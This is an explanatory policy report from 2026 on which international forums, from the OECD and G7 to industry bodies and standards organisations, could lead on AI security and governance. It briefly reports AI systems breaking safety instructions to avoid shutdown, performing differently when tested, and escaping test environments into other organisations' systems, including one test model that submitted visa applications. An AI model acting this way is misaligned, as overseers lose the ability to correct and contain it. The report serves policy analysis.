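# Which international forums are best placed to lead coordination on AI security and governance

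## What needs coordinating and what a forum needs to lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Governments, companies and international bodies discuss the dangers in many forums at once: the G7, the OECD, a series of AI summits, a network of government testing institutes, the United Nations, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. A forum here means a standing or recurring setting in which governments, companies or experts coordinate on AI. Which forum should lead depends on what needs coordinating.

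AI security risks are dangers to states and the public from advanced AI: its use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, model theft, loss of human control, and military use. All four cross borders, but in different ways.

Misuse is the first problem that needs international coordination, because machines in many countries run the same software and a flaw found in one country can be used against all of them. In 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets of data. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 scientists, described the case in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) and noted that the skill that helps defenders repair such flaws also helps attackers exploit them.

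Theft works differently. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. If intruders copy that file from a data centre in Texas and run it on rented machines on another continent, the developer cannot switch the copy off, see what they do with it, or stop them from training away its safeguards.

Loss of control is the least familiar of the four. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and the Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. An AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) could escape its operator's control in one country, run on cloud servers in a second and cause damage in a third. None of the three governments would have the authority to deal with it alone.

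Much of the danger in military use of AI is that governments may misread each other's actions. If one navy's autonomous drone fires on another navy's ship, the second government has to guess whether a person gave the order. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the legal research institute LawAI, includes a proposal for an agreement on such encounters. The proposal's precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

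AI governance in the wider sense also covers privacy, jobs, bias and access to the technology. These issues have an international side, but a government can do a good deal about them alone. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas against four reasons for states to act together: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape strict rules, wide differences in countries' capacity to govern, and national rules that do not fit together. It finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias mitigation. Jobs were not among the nine areas, but employment data that the Panel collected suggest that national institutions matter a lot there. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed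 to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect.

Access and security overlap in places. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI that predicts how proteins fold speeds up drug discovery and could also help someone develop a bioweapon. A decision about access can therefore be a decision about security. Not all governments put security first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the wide consultation before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A forum with nothing to offer on access may therefore struggle to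 interest many states in the rest of its work.

### Six tasks

LawAI sorted proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Two, joint research and benefit sharing, belong mostly to wider AI governance. Regrouping the other five and adding model testing gives six tasks that a forum might lead.

The first is scientific assessment of what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how certain those findings are. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which informs policy without prescribing it. The comparison is limited because the IPCC followed nearly two decades of multilateral assessments, and because climate scientists have rich data, while researchers on digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

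Setting standards means agreeing on what a careful developer does, such as how it tests a model, protects the weights and reports problems. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several possible memberships, including the ten countries and the European Union that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, and another that includes China. It concludes that different groupings suit different kinds of standard. One study in LawAI's review found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones.

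A third task is testing models for dangerous abilities, above all before release. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also warned that models may recognise a test and perform differently. Some methods that might catch this require access to the model's internals, which a company can refuse.

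Warning of incidents requires an incident channel, an agreed line for alerting others to a serious AI event. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents, which help people learn from past failures. But a developer that discovers someone has copied its best model needs a person it can call at any hour, and that person needs to know what counts as serious and whom to tell.

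Countries also need to coordinate their response after an alert. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends playbooks for AI security incidents that run from detection and containment to disclosure and repair. For international response, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on nuclear safety, where a convention sets out how countries request and provide help after an accident. The precedent is an imperfect fit because private companies control the critical systems in AI, and an emergency plan agreed only by governments would leave those companies out.

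The last task is agreeing and verifying limits. Verification means that others check whether a state or company keeps a commitment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it inspects nuclear sites. For AI, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, includes thresholds for the computation that goes into a model, rules for large clusters of chips, and restrictions on some research. The treaty's Director-General could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The paper concedes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests. States give up little by taking part in a scientific assessment, whereas verified limits might require them to open their data centres to foreign inspectors.

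### Kinds of forum and kinds of law

Six kinds of forum compete for these tasks. Each has a mandate, which is what its founding text or members authorise it to do.

| Kind of forum | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | States create or empower it by treaty; it has staff, rules and a budget | IAEA, World Trade Organization |
| Club of states | A limited group of governments meets, often without a founding treaty | G7, G20, BRICS |
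| Summit series | Governments take turns as host and shape the agenda | AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi |
| Network of agencies | Specialist officials from several countries work together directly | Network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) |
| Multi-stakeholder body | Companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments | ICANN, which manages internet domain names |
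| Bilateral channel | Two governments deal with each other directly | US–Soviet arrangements on incidents at sea |

Forums do not always fit one row. The OECD has a founding treaty and a permanent staff, but its restricted membership makes it work much like a club.

Their results also differ in legal force. Soft law consists of principles, codes and pledges that states or companies accept without legal obligation. Binding law creates a legal duty, usually because a state has ratified a treaty, and it generally applies to companies only once that state writes the duty into domestic law. A forum's type does not determine whether its results are binding. A treaty established the UN, but most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, while two governments in a bilateral channel can sign a binding agreement.

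Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise than binding treaties, which matters a lot in AI governance. It can also change behaviour. LawAI cites the Codex Alimentarius, a set of food standards that is recognised internationally but cannot be enforced. A common objection is that a pledge may create an appearance of agreement and little else. Binding treaties, however, cover only the states that join, and some critics consider them hard to monitor. Whether or not an instrument is binding, its text is a poor guide to its effect. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

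### Where the computing power sits

Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so the location of the machines is a fair first indication of which states a forum needs. The Panel estimated that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public information on about 500 systems up to March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they believe the split between countries is broadly representative. They also caution that a machine's location does not reveal its users, because many customers rent capacity over the internet. The Chinese share is the least certain figure, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat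 such data as a lower bound because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

A newer estimate uses a different method, tracing chips through customs records, and gives a similar picture. It appears in an October 2026 entry in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection from the research institute Epoch AI. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain here too. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. This uncertainty doesn't change the order of the two countries or their lead over everyone else.

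A forum without the United States would cover at most about a quarter of this computing power. China's absence appears to matter less on the same measure, but computing power understates China's weight. In 2025 Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models, against 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world, so a forum without China would miss about a third of these models. It could still do useful work on testing and standards, but it could hardly agree on limits, because the United States is unlikely to accept limits that China is free to ignore. Kerry and colleagues similarly see no broader consensus on military AI without a deal between the two countries.

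Companies matter as well as states. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A few small places also matter because of their role further up the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the Dutch firm ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Any scheme to verify limits by tracking chips would benefit from involving both Taiwan and the Netherlands, but Taiwan has no seat at the UN.

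### What a forum needs in order to lead

Membership is one of seven criteria for judging a forum:

- Membership of the states that host frontier AI: the United States and China above all, with the chip suppliers for some tasks.
- A mandate that reaches security: the General Assembly, for example, confined the Panel to "the non-military domain", so the Panel cannot assess military AI however expert its members are.
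- Technical skill and access to models: even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, and skilled staff can do little with a model they are not allowed to examine.
- Ability to keep secrets: test results may amount to instructions for an attack, and companies will not hand over their designs to a body that leaks.
- Speed: one study that the Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would grow between 11 and 64 times longer during a two-year negotiation.
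- Legitimacy: other states need to see the forum as entitled to act. UN figures show 118 countries, most of them in the global South, taking no part in the major discussions of AI governance.
- Staying power: a forum needs money, staff and a mandate that outlast a change of government or a host's loss of interest.

These criteria conflict. In April 2026 the makers of a new generation of models with strong hacking abilities, including Anthropic's Mythos, withheld them from general release and gave access to selected organisations, which could find and repair flaws in important software. Governments could face the same situation, holding a list of serious flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Five trusted agencies could share that list among themselves. If they sent it to all 193 UN members, it would reach governments willing to exploit the flaws, probably before the repairs were ready. Yet hospitals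 and power grids in the other 188 countries may run the same software, and their governments would have good reason to resent rules the five made without them.

The same trade-off affects what a forum can agree on. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in broader groups. According to LawAI, critics of very inclusive bodies fear slow talks that end in a lowest common denominator. Others argue that shutting out China risks a fractured and ineffective regime, or a collapse of negotiations over who is invited. The case for a smaller forum is stronger for sharing a list of unrepaired flaws, while the case for including China is stronger for limiting what the two leading powers may build.

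## From 2019: the OECD, the G7 and the G20

Groups of countries were working on AI several years before most governments treated it as a security issue. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, began in 2018 by bringing together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The experts met four times in about five months. In May 2019 the OECD's governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, which built on the experts' draft. Six non-member countries, including Brazil and Argentina, adhered at the same time. By February 2026 the Principles had 50 adherents, according to remarks by the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, to a panel in New Delhi, reported in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

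The principles are soft law. Five of them are for the people who develop and run AI systems, who should benefit society and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be open about how their systems work, keep them robust and secure, and answer for the results. Five further recommendations are for governments and cover subjects such as research funding and skills. When governments revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm, which bears directly on loss of control. But the principles contain no tests or thresholds, so two countries can both adhere to them while requiring very different things of their developers.

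The G20 took up the five principles almost word for word in June 2019, under Japan's presidency. The G20 includes large economies outside the OECD, so China, India and Russia endorsed the same language on safety and accountability as the United States. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the text probably got through partly because it committed nobody to anything specific. The OECD can survey its adherents and publish what they have done about the principles, but the G20 has no permanent secretariat and gave no office of its own that job.

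### From a scientific panel to a partnership

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. The United States, worried about burdens on innovation, was the only G7 country to stay out. The project started in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States among its 15 founding members. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented American membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

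The name changed to reflect the partnership's new role, which was to run projects rather than assess the science for governments. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The partnership had a small secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris. Much of its work overlapped with the OECD's own programme, and in July 2024 the members merged the two. The combined body kept the partnership's name, and its 44 members included India and Singapore, which are outside the OECD. China was not a member.

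Since the merger, the partnership has mostly supplied evidence and tools. Its ministers' priorities, as summarised by the OECD, include live data on computing capacity and AI investment, analysis of AI agents, and wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which companies use to describe how they manage risks. Computing data would help any forum that wanted to set limits, but the partnership has no power to set them. At the close of the G7 summit in Évian, President Emmanuel Macron of France, a co-founder of the project, called it "an initial structure" and said that governments now had to go further on regulation (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026).

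### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 moved quickly once chatbots had made advanced AI a political issue. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and by the end of October they had agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The seven governments and the European Union surely reached agreement faster because the code is voluntary.

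The code has 11 actions. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect model weights against theft. These risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that can copy themselves. These actions cover misuse, theft and loss of control, but not military use. Other actions concern labels for AI-made content, research priorities, technical standards and the protection of personal data. In 2024 some of the same companies made separate safety pledges at the AI summit in Seoul.

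At first nobody had a way to tell whether companies were following the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened its reporting framework in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that promised to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

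In each report, an organisation answers structured questions based on the 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists risk assessment, risk management, incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects covered. The OECD publishes the answers online and invites organisations to update them every year. Anyone can then compare, for example, how two developers say they test a model before release.

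Participation has grown slowly. The first 19 organisations published their reports in April 2025, and the total stood at 25 in early May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the digital policy advocacy group CAIDP. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published answers under a revised version of the framework, according to Japanese government figures reported in Akinai (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. Seven of the 31 were Japanese, the same number as in April 2025.

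Nobody audits the answers, and although the OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima process brand, CADE notes that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* says the brand still gives companies a reason to take part, and proposes that a council of governments, companies and civil society review the reports and recommend improvements. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), goes a bit further and suggests common risk indicators and peer review. Common indicators might make the bigger difference, because two companies that both say they test for cyber risks may be doing very different work, and a reviewer with only their prose descriptions can't easily tell which is doing more.

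The OECD analysed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It found that larger technology firms generally had more advanced practices, particularly for judging risks to society as a whole, and that few other organisations used tools such as watermarks to trace AI-made content. The analysis is a useful survey of what companies consider normal, but it relied on their own accounts, so the OECD could not establish whether developers had carried out the tests they described or whether those tests were any good.

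### What changed in May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The questionnaire is shorter and more structured. It separates model developers, firms that build applications and firms that only use them, so each answers just the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD, 2026). The OECD mainly wanted to bring in more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms.

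More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had promised to join the first round, were not on the list, nor was any leading Chinese developer. The OECD planned to use reports received by 1 September in its next analysis. A month later, there were only 31 published reports.

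Adding participants may do little for security, because only the developers of frontier models can report on how they guard the weights. From fifty reports by firms that use other companies' models, readers would learn a lot about how AI spreads through an economy but very little about theft or misuse. Full and comparable reports from the ten or so leading developers would be more useful, even if the total number of reports fell.

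In 2024 Japan set up a Friends Group for governments that support the spirit of the Hiroshima process. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union as members, extending the process far beyond the G7. But the group has a similar weakness, because its members don't have to make their companies report. Akinai observes that a larger group will not by itself produce more reporting.

G7 digital ministers praised the revised framework in their declaration of 29 May. According to the translation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they also agreed to start discussions with the OECD, the international network of testing institutes and others on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. Those discussions could eventually lead to the common indicators that the reports lack.

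### A common language for incidents

In 2024 the OECD also published definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or other legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment but being stopped by engineers before it does any damage.

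A common reporting framework followed in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the system. If regulators in Canada and South Korea both use these criteria, they can see whether the same kind of failure is occurring in both countries. At present they might describe it in different terms.

According to Digital Watch, Cormann told the New Delhi panel that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to build now, and that the common framework could grow into an international response centre. But the OECD's public incident monitor draws on news reports, so it would miss a theft that the developer did not disclose. Stolen weights that nobody has yet used would count at most as a hazard, not an incident. A response centre would also have to keep much of its information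 secret, while the OECD is used to publishing.

### Évian: executives at the table

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and invited AI executives to the leaders' summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June. The guests included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), this was only the second time that G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

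The lunch took place during a dispute among the governments. On 12 June the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic responded by shutting down two models worldwide without notice, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). America's closest allies lost access to tools they had hoped to use for cyber defence. Leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the models despite the ban, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

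The executives brought their own proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on structured access to frontier models, the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excludes China, according to a source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to companies like his. The companies also have their own reason to support a shared standards body, since it would spare them from having to satisfy different rules in every country.

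The lunch produced no binding commitments. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* cites several accounts that describe it as a conversation, not a negotiation. The leaders adopted nine declarations, none devoted to AI as such; the closest called for a safer digital space for minors. Their agreements on AI appear in texts on other subjects, where they supported common standards for evaluating AI models and asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. That group is part of the G7's finance work, and its members come from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It is a sensible place to discuss attacks on banks, but other agencies would have to deal with a biological threat or a runaway agent.

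The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues point out, although the leaders' own digital ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) attributes the thin results to France's decision to build an agenda that avoided subjects on which the United States would not engage, including broad-based governance of digital technology. The summit therefore left aside public guardrails on AI development, even though the developers attended. Bitter argues, more positively, that the substance of the digital commitments made up for their smaller number. The wording Bitter quotes touches on evaluation and cyber risks, but it sets no deadlines and gives no agency the right to examine a model.

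### After the summit

Macron told reporters that a group of democracies would build a platform over the following months to set common standards and share information about AI's effects on cyber security, but Canada had a more definite plan. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts in September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which includes China.

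G7 digital ministers discussed AI security again at an online meeting on 20 October, which also covered the protection of young people online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the talks on young people, but only the G7 and the OECD took part in those on security. In its statement as chair, France listed loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as risks. It also noted that G7 members need to coordinate how they identify and share information about risks and incidents.

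The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group that could act when a serious development affects several fields. Akinai explains that one might be needed because the G7 already has separate channels for digital policy, cyber security agencies, financial supervisors and diplomats. In an emergency, all four might start work at once, each with only part of the information. However, the group remained only an option, and the document was a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a declaration that all members adopt.

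France and Canada then went ahead with other partners. On 9 November they signed a declaration in Paris on evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, together with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration cites the Hiroshima process and Évian as groundwork and remains open to new signatures. The initial list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes none of the other G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom), which suggests that the G7 as a whole was not ready to commit to as much.

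### The G20 under the United States

The United States has used its 2026 G20 presidency to argue against new institutions. Before a two-day meeting that opened in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, notes that this position is about who may write rules, whatever they might contain. Kratsios, now a White House technology adviser, was one of the hosts. Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. China's embassy did not say whether China would take part.

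Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel either side, but Stan rightly notes that officials at home cite agreed G20 language, so a sentence against new oversight bodies could still have influence after the meeting. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an existing oversight body, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

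G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Doral, near Miami. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) quotes local experts who expect AI to be a major topic. A wide-ranging agreement looks unlikely, however. By July, Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to unnamed sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). That meeting could matter more for AI security than anything the other members negotiate.

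### How far these clubs can lead

The OECD offers more continuity than the G7. Japan, Italy, Canada and France have each held the G7 presidency since 2023, and the Hiroshima framework has continued under all four because OECD staff run the questionnaire, publish the answers and prepare the revisions. The leaders' silence at Évian did not stop that work, but it deprived the process of political support just when someone needed to press the missing companies to report. In 2027 the G7 presidency passes to the United States, whose current administration has shown little interest in new oversight.

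G7 leaders have given digital subjects plenty of attention in the past. These subjects took up 2,157 words, or 43%, of the leaders' communiqués in 2025, according to *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, an article in a volume published for the Évian summit. Bitter counts 47% of that year's commitments as digital. These figures don't measure how much governments then delivered. The digital share of commitments fell in 2026, when wars and economic disputes crowded the agenda.

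In June, the G7's members showed little of the shared outlook that is supposed to make a small group useful. Chatham House argues that the G7 has influence only when its members share values, trust each other and bar no subject from discussion, and that none of these conditions has held since Trump's second term began. That may be too pessimistic about officials below the level of leaders, who met in October to discuss loss of control and incident sharing. But an ally that has just lost access to a model overnight has good reason to build its own, and less reason to rely on joint arrangements that Washington can suspend.

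The lack of enforcement is a choice that the members could reverse. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. A similar scheme for AI might deny government contracts, chips or market access to developers that refuse outside tests. But most of that leverage is American, so the scheme would depend on the US government, which is now asking the G20 not to build new bodies.

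The task force is also relevant to the objection about China. China joined in 2007, long after the founders had written the first rules, so a small group can start a standard and widen it later. This approach may not work for frontier AI, because China needed access to the world's banks but has strong AI developers of its own. Amodei's proposal at Évian would also have kept China out of the chip trade altogether. To limit what both powers may build, the G7 would therefore need to include China from the beginning.

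The G7 has a modest precedent for including China. On 11 June, four days before the Évian summit, G7 and partner countries held a videoconference with China on global economic imbalances, which Macron said was the first such meeting in more than 20 years. A G7 host could arrange the same for AI without changing the group's membership. China is already a member of the G20, and the United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. But the G20 decides by consensus, so any new AI body there would still need American consent.

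## From 2023: company bodies, standards organisations and cyber agencies

G7 leaders can agree that developers should protect their models, but engineers have to work out how. Many of those engineers work through company associations, standards organisations and national cyber agencies, which can settle technical details but cannot commit a state to anything.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The FMF is a non-profit association that identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps companies share information with each other and with governments. According to the FMF's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies oversee it, and it does not lobby. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives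 in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations by June 2026.

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers: flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If testers at Google found a prompt that made several companies' chatbots explain how to grow a pathogen, Google could send it in confidence to the other five members, which could then repair their own models before the trick spread. Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The FMF had to design the arrangement around antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

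The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update doesn't say how many flaws were shared or repaired, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the exchange has made. The full agreement isn't public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion board, points out that this leaves it unclear whether or how anyone would enforce the agreement.

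Governments are still mostly outside this exchange. The FMF's founding mandate included sharing information with them, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do so, although several members had their own voluntary channels to the US government. The delay seems to have mattered. Meserole told the subcommittee that the hacking abilities of the 2026 models followed a trend of nearly two years. An AI system had found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in 2024, and in 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 unknown flaws in open-source software. Yet policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. The companies knew a good deal about what was coming, but the FMF had not passed that knowledge on to the people who needed to prepare.

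Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, which is reasonable because a company's lawyers may otherwise stop an engineer from warning a competitor. Meserole also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. This advice also suits companies that want to avoid new duties.

The Frontier Model Forum usefully distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. Sharing is continuous and runs in all directions, while an incident report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after a defined event. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report, and that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports because the company may not yet know what went wrong. The risk of unreliable reports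 is a good reason to ask for a full analysis later, but a weaker one for delaying the first alert. If someone has copied a model's weights, other developers and governments need to know before the investigation ends.

The FMF can help with warnings about shared outside threats and with technical standards. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so every member gains from hearing about it. Critics often object that companies cannot police themselves, because they profit from the same models whose dangers they are supposed to disclose. This objection is stronger when a company has failed to guard its weights or has released a model too early. Disclosing such failures may lose the company customers and help its competitors, so governments need to require it. The FMF also has no Chinese members. In his testimony, Meserole treats Chinese developers partly as a threat because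 of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gains many of its abilities without its safeguards.

### The White House accord

Self-policing is also the basis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, both FMF members, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text.

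*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and make sure that they do not enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

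The concern about unintended access came from real cases. Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. These voluntary disclosures count in favour of self-reporting, but outsiders cannot tell how many other cases the companies missed or withheld.

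At first the accord had no deadlines, and it still has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
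| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The audits have no required completion date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who begins work months later. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, which might make the six audits hard to compare even if each is done well.

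The task force had already told AI companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This may be the start of a national channel for reporting incidents, but US allies have no guaranteed place in it. If a model escaped from a test in California and entered a hospital network in Spain, the Spanish government might have to rely on the company or the US government to tell it.

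The outside audits may be the most useful part for other countries, because a government could ask to see one before it buys a model or lets hospitals use it. The accord also allows for its measures to become law later. But for now, the companies choose their own auditors, and the reports go to the companies' boards.

### How a standard comes about

Standards organisations write the criteria that auditors need. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. One member proposes a standard, and if enough others agree to contribute, a working group writes a draft. Many of the experts in these groups work for companies. The committee comments on the text and revises it, and then national bodies have 12 weeks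 to vote on a full draft. Each country has one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so no single country can block it.

| Body | Who decides | Usual pace | Work that bears on AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
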